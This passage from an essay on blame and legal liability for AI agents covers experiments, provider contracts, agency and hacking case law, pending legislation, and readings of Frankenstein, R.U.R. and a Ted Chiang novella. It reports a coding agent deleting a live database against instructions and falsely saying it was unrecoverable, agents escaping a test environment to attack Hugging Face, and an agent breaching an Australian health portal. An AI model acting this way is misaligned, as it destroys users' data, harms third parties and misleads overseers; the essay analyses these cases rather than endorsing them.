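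The experiments also leave out part of what creates a crumple zone, because participants read exactly what each party had done, including what the provider knew. After a real accident, the public may hear about the operator's mistake on the first day and about the provider's test results years later, or never. If learning about a provider's negligence reduces blame for the user, the user could be blamed more when that negligence stays unknown, even if no one planned it.

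Whether the blame is unfair depends on how much control the person had. In the original deletion, the developer could have read the command and refused it, so calling them a crumple zone would excuse too much. The term fits the careful version better, because the displayed command appeared to affect only test data, yet the developer would still be the easiest person to name in an incident report.

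### Whether people blame the right party

These studies can show which details change people's reactions, which helps anyone who has to predict how customers or a jury will respond. Carro and Lagnado chose their topic partly because legal judgements about causation often rely on common sense. But people's answers about an invented story may not match what they do when blaming someone has consequences.

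In *Does AI and Human Advice Mitigate Punishment for Selfish Behavior?* (2025), participants could give up some of their own pay to punish a person who had acted selfishly. They punished people about equally whether the selfish advice had come from an AI system or a human, but they rated those people's responsibility differently depending on its source. The finding about responsibility was exploratory and needs repeating.

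Even a perfect prediction of people's reactions would not show whether those reactions were justified. The 74 points of blame for the AI don't establish that it had the control and understanding that blame usually requires. Some participants may have meant only that the failure occurred in the system. If others wanted it punished, they would face the retribution gap, because nothing done to the software would count as the punishment they had in mind.

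Philosophers who base responsibility on how people blame one another have more reason to take such ratings seriously, but an average score can't establish that the blame is fitting. If most participants didn't know that the approval screen had named the live database, and excused the developer for that reason, the score would reflect their ignorance.

The study that split the AI in two gives a clearer reason for doubt. When the AI was split, the user received little more than half as much blame, despite making the same innocent request and knowing no more than before. The two averages can't both be right about what the user deserved, and more ratings would not show which one was wrong. A company could use this effect by describing its agent as a planner, a memory and a set of tools, and customers might then blame the people involved less for the same conduct.

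## What contracts, courts and legislators say

After a real deletion, lawyers would start with the contract between the provider and the account holder, which governs how those two divide a loss. The customers, who never signed it, would have to rely on the general law of negligence, defective products and computer misuse.

### What users agree to

*Accountable Agents in Software Engineering* (Treude, 2026) compares 14 terms of service and related documents from nine providers of AI coding tools, as they stood on 12 February 2026. Usually, the user owns whatever the tool produces and is responsible for checking it. Several providers also require an indemnity, a promise to cover another party's legal costs and losses. The table shows what six of the nine providers require of the user.

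| Provider | What the user gets and owes |
|---|---|
| OpenAI | Owns the output, but must check that it is accurate and suitable |
| Anthropic | Owns the output, but uses the service and its actions at their own risk |
| GitHub Copilot | Must make sure that suggestions break no law and infringe nobody's rights |
| Replit | Must indemnify Replit for losses that result from their use of the platform |
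| Cursor | Must indemnify the company over unauthorised use, violations of law and content they submit |
| JetBrains | Must indemnify the company over claims about their inputs and outputs |

Treude mainly objects that these documents treat delegating a task as just another way of using a tool. Under them, the user is equally responsible for a line of code the tool suggested and for a long series of changes the agent planned and carried out alone. Treude would rather attach responsibility to particular events, such as starting an action, approving a plan or merging a change, and record it as part of normal work.

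He also points out that developers may see the terms only once, when they create an account, and that the product rarely reminds them of their duties. So the developer who approved the deletion without reading it had quite possibly also accepted the terms, including the duty to check, without reading them.

### The terms at the end of 2026

OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026), updated on 13 November, make users responsible for what the company's "dots and related agentic features" do on their behalf. Users decide what access, authority and instructions to give these features. They must also provide oversight that suits the task and its possible consequences, including setting limits and reviewing actions. A user who approved a deletion without reading the request would probably not meet that requirement. However, these terms may not cover Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, because it has a separate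 clause, which only warns that generated code may be subject to other people's licences.

Anthropic has two sets of terms, and which one applies depends on the account. Under Anthropic's *Consumer Terms of Service* (2025), individual subscribers are responsible for all "Actions", which include manipulating software and processing data. They agree not to rely on an action without independently confirming that it was right. They can recover at most the greater of $100 and what they paid in the previous six months, and they must indemnify Anthropic against claims arising from their use.

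Business customers accept Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service* instead. Except for indemnities, these terms limit what either side can recover from the other to the fees paid over the previous 12 months. They also exclude indirect losses, and list lost data as an example.

Suppose the employer in the deletion case had paid $20,000 in fees over the year, and rebuilding the records cost $500,000. Under terms like these, the employer could recover no more than $20,000 even if it proved that the provider was at fault, and the provider would argue that it owed nothing for lost data. A developer who had used a personal subscription for work could be in a worse position, having personally promised to indemnify the provider. Courts don't always enforce such clauses, and Anthropic acknowledges in its consumer terms that some jurisdictions forbid them.

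Providers do promise customers some protection, but it is narrow. Both OpenAI and Anthropic will defend certain paying customers against claims that the output infringes someone's intellectual property. OpenAI withdraws this protection if the customer disabled or ignored its safety features. Neither promise would help a company whose agent had deleted its records. For previews of new features, Anthropic's *Service Specific Terms* rule out any indemnity and cap liability at $1,000 or a year's fees, whichever is less.

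Other technology companies write similar terms. *Agentic AI* (2026), a briefing by the law firm Clifford Chance, warns that customers usually bear the risk of an agent's actions unless they negotiate hard. Many customers can't negotiate. According to the National Law Review's *Meta's New Commercial Terms*, Meta made business customers entirely responsible for AI errors from 30 October 2026, and told any business that disagreed to stop using its products commercially.

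The developer platform Vercel at least explains why a customer should pay for a mistake by Vercel's AI. In *Updates to Legal Terms June 2026* (2026), the company argues that the customer's settings and permissions determine what the AI may do. As with unread approvals, that argument is weak when the AI does something the customer didn't expect.

British law gives customers a little more protection by default. Mondaq's *Spotlight On Agentic AI* explains that a 1982 Act adds a term to these contracts requiring the supplier to use reasonable care and skill. Suppliers often replace it with a promise to follow good industry practice, which might include testing the agent before release, starting it on tightly restricted tasks and documenting its known limitations. Neither term guarantees that the agent will get things right.

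### What Replit did after its agent deleted a database

The best-known deletion by a coding agent happened in July 2025. Jason Lemkin, who runs SaaStr, a business for software founders, was building an application with Replit's agent and had told it to make no more changes. It deleted his live database anyway, including records on about 1,200 executives and a similar number of companies. The agent then wrote that the data could not be restored, but Lemkin got it back.

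Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, said publicly that the deletion was unacceptable and should never have been possible, and he offered a refund. Replit started to separate test databases from live ones automatically and announced a mode in which users could plan with the agent without letting it change the code. A provider relying on its terms could instead have replied that Lemkin used the product at his own risk.

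Yet the terms that Treude examined, dated 8 August 2025, a few weeks after the deletion, still require users to indemnify Replit and disclaim responsibility for loss from errors. A company can publicly take responsibility for one failure without accepting a legal duty to pay for the next. But other users may not get the same response, because Lemkin had a large online audience and Replit might have referred someone without one to the terms.

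### Why a coding agent is not a legal agent

Courts apply agency law to people who act on behalf of others. An agent is someone who agrees to act for another person, the principal, under that person's control. The agent's actions bind the principal in three main situations. These are easiest to follow in the deletion case with a human contractor in place of the coding agent.

- **Actual authority.** The contractor has it if the company's words or conduct give him good reason to believe that the company wants him to do something. A request to clear out test records gives him authority to delete test records. It doesn't extend to the live database.
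- **Apparent authority.** This protects outsiders. If the company has led its hosting firm to believe that the contractor may cancel services, the firm can rely on his cancellation even if the company had privately forbidden it.
- **Ratification.** The company can adopt an unauthorised act afterwards, for example by accepting its benefits, and the act then counts as if it had been authorised. Normally the company must know the important facts. But a principal who knows that it is missing some of them, and goes ahead without asking, may be bound too.

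Under these rules, approving a command without reading it would weaken the developer's position. If a contractor showed the developer a command that plainly named the live database and got a "yes", the contractor could argue that he had actual authority, because actual authority depends on what he could reasonably believe and not on whether the developer was paying attention. The rule on ratification also works against people who choose not to look.

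But the coding agent isn't a contractor. As Dickinson Wright's *It Wasn’t Me, It Was My AI Agent* (2026) explains, the Restatement (Third) of Agency, an influential summary of American law, treats a computer program as an instrument of the person using it. A program cannot consent to act for anybody, owe loyalty or pay damages. The provider usually isn't the customer's agent either. According to Loyal Agents, a project that collects such terms, OpenAI's business agreement describes the company and its customers as independent contractors.

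Denying the machine this status makes it harder for its user to escape liability. An employer can sometimes avoid liability for what an employee did on a "frolic", the legal term for an errand entirely of the employee's own. Dickinson Wright, an American law firm, argues that a company can't use this defense for software, because the software is only its tool.

The firm goes too far when it adds that anyone who uses a tool is responsible for what the tool does. A driver whose brakes fail without warning is using the car, but isn't negligent if the car was properly maintained. In the careful version of the deletion, where everybody took sensible precautions, the developer and the employer could make the same defence. Treating the agent as an instrument rules out blaming the agent, but it doesn't make the user liable without fault.

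Contracts can make customers liable for what their AI agents do. American banks have begun to write rules for customers who let agents use their accounts. According to Realtid's *Bankerna*, a Swedish news report, Wells Fargo has since 24 November 2026 treated an agent's instructions as if the customer had initiated and approved them. Customers are liable even when the agent exceeds its mandate, until they notify the bank that they have withdrawn the agent's permission. This is harsher than the law on human agents, under which a principal can often disown an act that nobody authorised or appeared to authorise. Kacy Kim, a marketing professor, objected that consumers approve goals without approving every click.

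### What courts have taken from agency law

Some statutes call software an "agent", which can mislead. Nearly every American state has adopted the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, under which "electronic agents" can form a binding contract that no human reviewed. The contract binds the person using the program, but the program isn't a party to it.

In the Canadian case *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the airline tried unsuccessfully to avoid responsibility for what its chatbot told a customer. According to Barnes Law's *AI Liability In Business Contracts* (2026), Jake Moffatt asked the chatbot about fares for bereaved passengers. The chatbot said Moffatt could buy a full-price ticket and claim the discount within 90 days, but the airline's policy did not allow such claims. Air Canada argued that the chatbot was responsible for its own statements. The tribunal in British Columbia treated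 the chatbot as part of the airline's website and held Air Canada liable for negligent misrepresentation, even though another page on the site had the correct information.

That decision comes from a small claims tribunal, whose rulings don't bind other courts, and it concerns wrong information rather than a destructive action. Still, its reasoning would apply easily to an employer that told customers its coding agent had deleted their records on its own.

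In *Mobley v. Workday*, a federal court in California applied agency law to a software provider. Derek Mobley applied for many jobs at companies that used Workday's software to screen applicants, and claimed that the software discriminated against him. American laws against hiring discrimination cover an employer's agents. In 2024 the court let his claim proceed on the theory that Workday was such an agent, because employers had allegedly given it part of their traditional job of rejecting candidates.

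The alleged agent here is the company Workday, not its software, and the ruling didn't decide whether anybody had discriminated. But it suggests that a provider that makes decisions on its customers' behalf, rather than just selling them a tool, might take on some of their legal duties. This reasoning would be hard to apply to the provider of a coding agent, because Mobley could rely on a statute that mentions agents and the customers in the deletion case probably couldn't.

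### Whose access it is

Hacking laws raise the more basic question of who has entered a computer system when an agent logs in. A federal appeals court first faced this question in *Amazon v. Perplexity*. Perplexity makes a web browser called Comet, whose AI assistant can shop for users. According to Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026), Amazon complained that the assistant, acting at customers' request, entered their password-protected accounts without identifying itself as an AI agent and against Amazon's terms.

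Amazon sued under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal law against hacking, and its Californian equivalent. On 9 March 2026 a district court temporarily barred the assistant from customers' accounts, reasoning that Amazon had not authorised Perplexity's access, even if customers had. On 4 August the Court of Appeals for the Ninth Circuit lifted the ban. Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026) summarises the decision as finding that the user, not the AI tool, "accesses" the website for the purposes of the Act.

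Mealey's *9th Circuit Vacates Injunction In Amazon Suit Against Perplexity* (2026) reports that the judges noted the limits of their decision, which concerned a preliminary order. The case therefore continues, and Amazon said it remained confident of winning.

The ruling protects providers and people who want to use an agent of their choice on a large website. The Knight First Amendment Institute had joined two civil liberties groups in urging the court to reject Amazon's broader reading of the law, according to its *Ninth Circuit Vacates Injunction Against Perplexity's AI Agents*. But if the user is treated as the one entering a system, they may also be the trespasser. If a developer's agent finds a password and uses it to log in to another company's system, the developer might have to explain an entry they knew nothing about.

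That developer would have a decent defence, because the Act prohibits *intentional* access without authorisation and the developer, unlike Perplexity's users, who had asked the assistant to go to Amazon, had not asked for any such access. The provider would have a similar defence, so there could be an intrusion for which no one is liable under the Act.

### When the provider is also the user

Two incidents in 2026 tested this with the complication of a separate user removed. Both involved OpenAI's agents, and OpenAI itself was running them.

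The first incident began in a training run between May and July. About 700 of OpenAI's agents got out of a test environment meant to be isolated and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) reports that OpenAI identified its agents as the attackers on 21 July. The intrusion had reportedly gone unnoticed for about a week (Free Press Journal, *OpenAI Breached Australia's Government Health Portal, PM Albanese Calls It 'Unacceptable'*).

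The second took much longer to come out. In an internal evaluation, OpenAI had an agent research public spending on medicines. The agent breached a portal for statistics on Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, and retrieved files that weren't public. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had reached patients' records. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) uses emails and text messages that a minister tabled in parliament to reconstruct what followed.

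| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent breaches the portal |
| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team records the incident during a review of past runs |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails a public mailbox at Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare |
| 11 September | The agency's staff see the email during a daily check |
| 15 September | They confirm the weakness that OpenAI described |
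| 19 September | The prime minister's office has learned of the breach |
| 24 September | Prime Minister Anthony Albanese makes it public |

The agent got in when it was still 18 June in the United States, and Tom's Hardware's *Australian PM says OpenAI took 84 days to email agency* counts 84 days from that date to the email. OpenAI apparently didn't know about the intrusion for roughly the first eight weeks. ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’* reports that OpenAI attributed the delay over the last four weeks, after it had found out, to "validating and investigating the facts".

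OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, eventually spoke to Albanese by telephone and, by Albanese's account, conceded that the company's protocols "were not up to scratch". The Australian government also had lapses to answer for, because its own security agencies had missed the breach and its staff checked the mailbox only once a day.

In both cases, there is little doubt that OpenAI is the responsible company. It trained the model, set the task, chose what the agent could access and was supposed to monitor it. Terms that shift responsibility from the provider to the user don't help OpenAI because it was both, and under the reasoning in *Amazon v. Perplexity* the access would be OpenAI's own.

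It is hard to say what OpenAI is responsible for. Australia's deputy prime minister, Richard Marles, compared the breach to climbing over a low fence and stressed that nobody had asked the agent to do it, according to KBIA's *OpenAI's breach of Australian health department website prompts rebuke* (2026). He meant the lack of instruction as a warning about the technology, but a defence lawyer could use the same fact, because crimes of this kind usually require that somebody intended the access or at least knew about it. A government taskforce was asked to consider whether there had been an offence.

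Negligence fits these events better because it doesn't require intent. *Panel* (Keith, 2026) reports a discussion in Washington at which experts asked whether OpenAI had isolated the training environment properly, monitored the agents and acted fast enough once it knew. Aaron Rieke, a former Federal Trade Commission official, said lawyers would pursue the company rather than the model.

A nonprofit called Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology is already suing OpenAI under California's computer access and unfair competition laws. OpenAI is contesting the case, citing the technical report it published and a model it held back for falling short of its safety standards.

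### Laws in force and laws on paper

Legislators have started to close off some of the excuses. This is how the main measures stood in early December 2026:

| Measure | What it does or would do | Status |
|---|---|---|
| California's AB 316 | Bars the defence that an AI system caused the harm autonomously | In force since 1 January 2026 |
| AI Agent Accountability Act (US) | Would make providers and users liable for some hacking by agents | Announced on 1 October 2026, not law |
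| AI AGENT Act (US) | Would give certain consumer agents a duty to serve their users' interests | Introduced in the Senate on 21 July 2026, not law |
| AI LEAD Act (US) | Would class AI systems as products, so that victims could bring product liability claims | Proposed, not law |
| EU Product Liability Directive | Applies strict liability to software, including AI | Adopted in 2024; member states must apply it from 9 December 2026 |
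| EU AI Liability Directive | Would have made fault easier to prove in cases involving AI | Withdrawn in 2025 |

AB 316 is the closest any legislature has come to addressing Matthias's responsibility gap. It bars anyone who developed, modified or used an AI system that allegedly caused harm from claiming as a defense that the system caused the harm autonomously. In the deletion case, the provider, the employer and the developer could not defend themselves simply by blaming the agent.

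It doesn't affect their other defences. A defendant can still argue that it didn't cause the loss, that nobody could have foreseen the loss, or that somebody else was at fault. A defendant in California can therefore still make Matthias's claim that nobody could have predicted what the machine would do. In the careful version of the deletion, the customers might lose even if they sued everyone.

Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Chris Murphy, a Democrat, introduced the AI Agent Accountability Act. In the bill, "developer" means the company that makes an agent and "operator" means whoever runs it. According to MeriTalk's *Hawley, Murphy Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Hold AI Agents Liable for Hacking*, operators would be liable if they knowingly ran an agent that recklessly caused damage by hacking. Providers would face criminal and civil liability if they knew, or had reason to know,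 that an agent could hack and failed to put reasonable safeguards in place.

Under the clause on providers, prosecutors would have to show that OpenAI had reason to know what its agents could do, not that it intended them to enter anyone's servers. After the summer of 2026, that would not be difficult. The clause on operators is odder because it seems to depend on whether the *agent* was reckless, and recklessness normally means consciously ignoring a risk. A court would probably have to consider what a person in the agent's position would have known, or else look at the operator's conduct instead.

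Dickinson Wright noted in November that no federal statute currently covers liability for AI agents. The Hawley and Murphy bill wouldn't cover most mistakes by coding agents. In the deletion case, the developer approved the command and worked for the company that owned the database, so it would be hard to call the result hacking.

Europe's new product rules are broader because they cover harm from any cause, as long as the product was defective. If the technology is so complex that proving a defect would be excessively difficult, a court can presume one on weaker evidence. Manufacturers can't contract out of this liability, so a $100 cap would not protect them.

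Even so, the directive would do little about the deletion in the invented example. Only individuals can claim under it, so the employer can't. It treats the destruction of data as damage, but excludes data used for professional purposes, such as a company's customer database. Someone whose agent wiped their family photographs would have a much better claim. The new rules also apply only to products that reach the market after the deadline.

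The European Commission proposed the AI Liability Directive in 2022 for claims that depend on fault. It would have let courts presume, under certain conditions, that a defendant's breach of duty had caused the AI system's harmful output. Courts could also have ordered companies to disclose evidence about high-risk systems. The Commission abandoned it because the member states and the parliament showed no sign of agreeing. European victims who can't use the product rules must rely on each country's ordinary law and show how a particular failure led to a particular command.

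### Whether the provider or the user should pay

Hawley argues that an AI agent is a product and that people who make a product recklessly should pay for the damage. MeriTalk's *Hawley Calls for New AI Regulations, Liability Rules* reports that he expects companies to take more care over training if they know they would be liable. The Replit case supports him, since a single change by the provider removed a danger that each user would otherwise have had to manage alone. The Medicare case also supports him, because for four weeks only OpenAI knew of the breach, and it had little legal reason to hurry.

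Users also seldom had a real choice about the risk. Someone who must accept Meta's terms or leave has not agreed to bear the cost of AI errors the way two companies agree on a price.

The argument for holding the user responsible is that the user decides what the agent can access and knows what is at stake there. A provider can't tell from a password whether a database contains scrap data or the only copy of a company's records. If providers had to pay for every loss, some employers would have less reason to keep backups, and their more careful competitors would share the cost through higher prices. Some users also want the harm. In the dice experiments by Köbis and colleagues, machines were more willing than people to carry out a dishonest order, and it would be strange to make the provider alone pay for harm that a user ordered.

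Hawley's bill would make reckless users liable as well. That seems right to me in principle, but the principle alone doesn't show where the money goes.

If a court held the provider and the employer jointly liable to the customers for $500,000, the customers could collect from whichever company was able to pay. The two companies would then divide the loss under their contract, and under terms like those now in use the employer might bear nearly all of it. A legislature that wants providers to have the incentive Hawley describes would also have to limit those clauses, as the European directive does for individuals.

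Joint liability also fails when nobody can pay, or when several parties have modified an open-source model and no single provider is responsible for it. The panel in Washington discussed compulsory insurance for the largest losses, modelled on the Price-Anderson Act, which has required US nuclear plant operators to carry insurance since 1957. Keith describes it as a remedy for catastrophes, so a small company that lost its customer records would still have to find a lawyer and check the contract terms.

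## Stories about what a maker owes

A contract sets out what a provider owes its customers, and the law adds some duties to strangers. Fiction writers have imagined makers who signed no contract and whose creations have minds of their own. Such a maker may owe something to the creation as well as to the people it harms, and the two duties can conflict.

### Victor Frankenstein runs away

In Shelley's *Frankenstein, or The Modern Prometheus* (1818), a student named Victor Frankenstein builds a living man out of parts from dead bodies. While he works, he imagines a new species blessing him as its creator, and he thinks no father could deserve a child's gratitude so completely. He gives no thought to what he will owe the creature. He also takes a shortcut by making it about eight feet tall, because small parts slow him down.

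In Mary Shelley's *Frankenstein*, the creature opens its eyes one November night, and its looks disgust Victor, its maker, so much that he runs out of the room. He falls asleep and wakes to find it beside his bed, stretching out a hand. He runs again. The next day he finds his rooms empty and claps his hands for joy. He doesn't search for the creature or warn anybody about it.

Karaali (2024) points out in *Can ChatGPT be a lovable monster?* that the creature is innocent of any crime at this stage. It learns to speak and read by spying on a poor family, and secretly gathers their firewood. When it shows itself, they drive it away. It pulls a drowning girl from a river, and a man who sees them together shoots it. Nearly two years after Victor ran from it, it meets his little brother William, learns the boy's surname and strangles him.

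### The creature's case against its maker

When Victor meets the creature again, on a glacier in the Alps, it proposes a bargain: "Do your duty towards me, and I will do mine". It argues that Victor owes it a chance of happiness because he gave it life. It says it was good until misery made it cruel, and will be good again if he makes it a companion.

The claim about duty echoes the title page of the first edition, where Shelley quotes Adam in Milton's *Paradise Lost* asking whether he ever requested God to make him. Victor partly accepts the claim, admitting that he feels for the first time what a creator's duties are.

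The creature's excuse is less convincing. Misery explains why it came to hate people, but it chose to kill a child and then framed a servant for the murder. Standing over Victor's dead body, it condemns itself and asks only whether it should be considered the only criminal when all humankind had sinned against it. That seems fair. The creature can defend its conduct, understand criticism and feel remorse, so it is much closer than a coding agent to being what Nyholm calls a responsible agent. It is guilty despite Victor's neglect, and Victor is still responsible for that neglect.

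The literary scholar Donna Mitchell argues that Victor is the true monster of *Frankenstein* because he abandons the creature. She holds him directly or indirectly responsible for everything that happens, because he set off the chain of events. But that only makes him a cause. The better case against him rests on particular things he could have done and didn't, and the clearest of these come after the first murder.

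### Justine's conviction

William was wearing a small portrait of his mother. The creature takes it from his body and slips it into the dress of Justine Moritz, a servant of the Frankenstein family, who is asleep in a barn after searching for the boy. Another servant finds the portrait in her pocket, and Justine can't explain how it got there.

By then Victor has glimpsed the creature in a flash of lightning near the place where William died, and he is certain it is the killer. He says nothing at the trial because he expects the court to acquit Justine. He also thinks people would dismiss his story as madness, especially since he fell ill with a fever straight after the night he made the creature. The judges convict Justine. She then confesses to the murder because her confessor has threatened her with excommunication and hell, and she is executed.

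Victor may be right that nobody would have believed him. If so, he is to blame only for not trying, like Fischer's man on the beach. But Victor can't be sure. Near the end of the book he tells everything to a magistrate, who hears him out, half believes him, and objects only that the creature might be impossible to catch. By then, most of the people an earlier warning might have protected are dead.

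The evidence pointed to Justine, but she never had even nominal control over the creature, so she isn't quite the "moral crumple zone" that Elish describes. A provider would be silent in the same way as Victor if it knew that its agent sometimes used stray passwords and said nothing about it while a customer dismissed a developer over a deletion.

Victor's silence towards his fiancée, Elizabeth, is even harder to excuse, because this time he had to convince only one person who trusted him, not a court. The creature has threatened to be with him on his wedding night. Victor promises to tell Elizabeth his secret the day after the wedding, as Athenaeum Review's *Sciences and Arts* recounts, but the creature kills her before he can.

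### Making the creature or abandoning it

Readers often take *Frankenstein* as a warning against scientific hubris. Editors at Marymount University who annotated Shelley's first edition find this theme more in that edition than in the 1831 revision. They think Victor's own hubris is to blame for what follows in the first edition, while in the revision he is at the mercy of fate. If his fault lies in making the creature, he had already done wrong before it opened its eyes, and treating it kindly would not have changed that.

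Latour rejects this reading in his essay "Love Your Monsters". The Breakthrough Institute's *The Monsters of Bruno Latour*, which introduces the essay, summarises his view that Victor's sin was the fright that led him to abandon his creation, and that people should raise their technologies as they would their children. Latour thinks that blaming the invention hides this worse fault. This idea of responsibility is more conventional than his citizen-gun because it puts a duty on one man.

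Much of the plot of *Frankenstein* supports Latour. The creature gathers firewood and saves a child before it hurts anyone, and its first request is for company. But Victor's care could not have changed how strangers reacted to a man eight feet tall, and Victor had chosen that height to save time. He was at fault for making the creature carelessly, which is different from making it at all or abandoning it.

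Josephine Johnston takes a similar view in an essay for MIT Press's 2017 edition of the novel, which was published for "scientists, engineers, and creators of all kinds". According to The Hastings Center's *What Do We Owe Our Creations?*, she says Victor's error was not thinking harder about what his work might lead to. She contrasts him with the scientists who met at Asilomar, California, in the mid-1970s to consider the implications of recombinant DNA research. Unlike Victor, they had stopped their work to think about the harm it might do.

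Latour's advice is also little help in deciding whether to make a thing at all. Neyrat, in *The "Political Ecology" of Bruno Latour*, criticises him for promoting technological development. Victor faces the decision a second time when he agrees to make the companion and then, with the work half done, tears her apart. He fears that the pair might have children who would threaten humanity, and he realises that she might refuse to keep a bargain made before she existed. The creature takes revenge by killing Victor's closest friend and then Elizabeth.

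Readers who blame Victor for making the creature could see his refusal to make another as his first responsible act, while those who blame him for abandoning it could see a second desertion. The comparison with parents doesn't settle the disagreement, because a parent's duty to one child doesn't obviously include a duty to produce another.

On his deathbed, Victor Frankenstein says he doesn't find his past conduct blameworthy. He says he had a duty to make the creature as happy as he could, but a greater duty to his fellow humans. He seems right about which duty came first, but the defence is strange because he let a fellow human hang to keep his secret. According to a note on the novel by Romantic Circles, a scholarly website, Victor accepts responsibility only sporadically in the later chapters.

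### The managers of the robot factory

Victor works alone, so readers have only one maker to argue about. In Čapek's *R.U.R. (Rossum's Universal Robots)* (1920), the play that introduced the word "robot", the maker is a company. Čapek subtitled the Czech original a "collective drama". The company manufactures artificial workers of flesh and sells them all over the world. Employers use them to replace people, governments arm them, and eventually the robots rise up and kill almost everyone. The managers are trapped in a house on the factory's island, where they spend some of their last hours arguing over who is to blame.

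Dr Gall, the head of physiology, says that Europe committed a crime when it taught robots to fight. Alquist, the head of construction, answers that the crime was making robots. Harry Domin, the general manager, still doesn't regret making them, because he wanted to free people from degrading work. Alquist replies that nobody else wanted that. Old Rossum, the inventor, was trying to do without God, the younger Rossum was after money, and the shareholders want dividends.

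Responsibility depends less on the founders' aims than either man supposes. Both Rossums were dead before the wars began. Domin's aim was generous, but he kept selling robots after governments had started using them as soldiers. From then on, his responsibility depended on what he knew rather than on what he had once hoped for.

Gall then confesses that he secretly made some of the robots more like people, including more irritable. When asked whether he had realised what might follow, he admits that he had to reckon with the possibility. So he had control and knew of the risk, and he hid his work from colleagues who might have stopped him.

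Domin's wife, Helena, interrupts to say that the changes were her idea. She had come to the island ten years earlier as president of a humanitarian league, and she hoped that robots with souls would understand people and not hate them. Gall tries to protect her by insisting that he acted for his own satisfaction. Her request doesn't excuse him, because he was the expert and could have refused. She is harder to judge, because she meant well and couldn't have assessed the danger herself, but she too kept the plan from everyone else it could harm.

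Busman, who looks after the company's money, is unimpressed by both confessions. Gall altered only a few hundred robots out of millions, so Busman thinks the changes hardly mattered. He blames the uprising on there being too many robots, but denies that this was the managers' fault, because demand controls production and the whole world wanted robots.

Both halves of this defence are weak. A few hundred robots could be enough to lead the rest, so the contribution could be large even though the number is small. The point about demand is weak because the company has the only copy of Rossum's formula, so customers could not have gone elsewhere if it had stopped selling. That point might have some force in a competitive market, where another firm would have filled the orders.

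The customers are still responsible for what they did with the robots, above all for arming them. Busman treats their demand as a force like an avalanche, but it consisted of people placing orders and other people accepting them. Alquist comes closer to the truth when he accuses science, technology, Domin, himself and everyone else in the room, but he blames Gall, who secretly made a dangerous change, no more than people who never heard of it.

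Helena has also secretly burned the formula to end production, because she was frightened that women had stopped having children. The managers had hoped to trade the formula for their lives. No new robots can be made without it, so the victorious robots will die out too. They spare Alquist, the one manager who blamed himself, because he works with his hands. Later they demand that he rediscover the formula, which he can't do, and he is left to answer to them for the whole company.

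English readers may know a milder version of the play. The website guide *R.U.R. (Rossum's Universal Robots)* notes that Paul Selver's translation merged two robot characters and considerably toned down the ending.

### A pet that doesn't want to miss a month

In *R.U.R.*, before his secret experiments, Gall works openly on giving robots a sense of pain so that they will stop damaging themselves. In Chiang's *The Lifecycle of Software Objects* (2010), the company Blue Gamma sells "digients", digital creatures that live in a virtual world and learn as young animals do. Blue Gamma, by contrast, gives its creatures circuit-breakers that block pain, so that sadists will have no use for them, but it has no way to protect them from neglect.

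Blue Gamma doesn't always treat the digients' experience as worth protecting. Shortly before the launch, a digient repeats a swear word it picked up from a trainer. One of the founders orders the staff to restore every digient to its state three days earlier, which erases their memory of the first time they rolled down a hill. Derek, who designs their bodies, later reads about a customer who keeps restoring her disobedient pet to an earlier version. He thinks a digient isn't a video game to replay until the score is perfect. In *Gary K. Wolfe reviews Ted Chiang*, Wolfe (2010) notes that the corporate world in the story views digients as products, not sentient beings.

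The digients grow more demanding as they get older, and many customers suspend them. One owner suspends a digient called Tibo for a month. When Tibo comes back, he insists that last month's outing was yesterday, and he is sad when his friends convince him otherwise. Jax, a digient whom the former zookeeper Ana helps to raise, concludes, "I not want be suspended. Not want miss month."

Suspension doesn't hurt Tibo or take away anything he has already had, but he minds it because his friends' lives went on without him. A duty to avoid causing pain would therefore not cover the wrong done to him. Volunteers at the shelters for unwanted digients face the same difficulty. Some keep the digients running, while others restore them every few days so they never notice how long they have waited for a home.

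### Who decides after the company closes

Blue Gamma then goes out of business. Kara.Reviews' *The Lifecycle of Software Objects* describes how Ana and Derek end up among a small group of owners who keep their digients running. Unlike Victor, who could never stop being the creature's maker, a company can dissolve, and its duties may end with it. Ana keeps Jax, and Derek keeps Marco and Polo. Nobody makes them take over, but they do so because they raised the digients.

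Caring for the digients becomes expensive. Most users leave the virtual world for a newer one where the digients can't run, and the owners can't afford to have the software rewritten. *The Moth and the Bat* (Yaziji, 2024) attributes the digients' obsolescence to the logic of digital capitalism. A company called Binary Desire offers to pay for the rewrite if it can copy some of the digients and train the copies as sexual partners for its customers.

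Marco is willing to accept the offer. Ana thinks the digients don't have enough experience to make such a choice, and she won't agree to it for Jax. Derek is less sure. He and other owners have considered incorporating their digients to give them legal rights, and Marco argues that being free to decide includes being free to make mistakes. Age can't settle the question, because nobody knows when a digient becomes an adult. Derek eventually accepts the offer for Marco.

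One problem with treating this as Marco's decision is that Derek has his own reasons for saying yes. Ana is considering a job that would require her to use a drug-like patch to bond with another company's digients, and he wants to spare her that. A guardian who gains from a choice is badly placed to judge whether the person making it is competent.

The other problem is that Marco will stay with Derek, while a copy of him will live with strangers and learn to want what Binary Desire's customers want. Victor worried that the companion might refuse a bargain made before she existed. He saw her refusal only as a danger to other people, but it would also have been fair. Marco's copy could object for the same reason, but Binary Desire intends to train it not to want to.

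So even if Marco is old enough to decide for himself, that doesn't mean he can decide for the copy. A reasonable test of his competence would be whether he understands what he is agreeing to and could refuse without losing Derek's care. He would also need a way to change his mind later, but once the copy has left, nothing he decides can restore its old life.

### What the years add

Shelley can follow one man's responsibility as it changes over the years, whereas philosophers usually describe a case at the moment of harm and ask who was responsible for it. On the first night Victor owes the creature care. After William's death he owes his neighbours a warning, then Justine his testimony, and before the wedding he owes Elizabeth the truth. Each silence makes the next confession harder, because he would have to explain the earlier silences too. As The Frailest Thing's *Reading Frankenstein*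 puts it, an action released into the world doesn't simply dissipate. Blaming Victor only for the first night would leave out most of these later failures.

In Shelley's novel, an explorer writes down what Victor tells him, including what the creature told Victor. The Frailest Thing argues that readers have to judge how far to trust each of these first-person accounts from motivated witnesses. Investigators of a real accident have a similar task, whereas a philosopher's example normally states who knew what.

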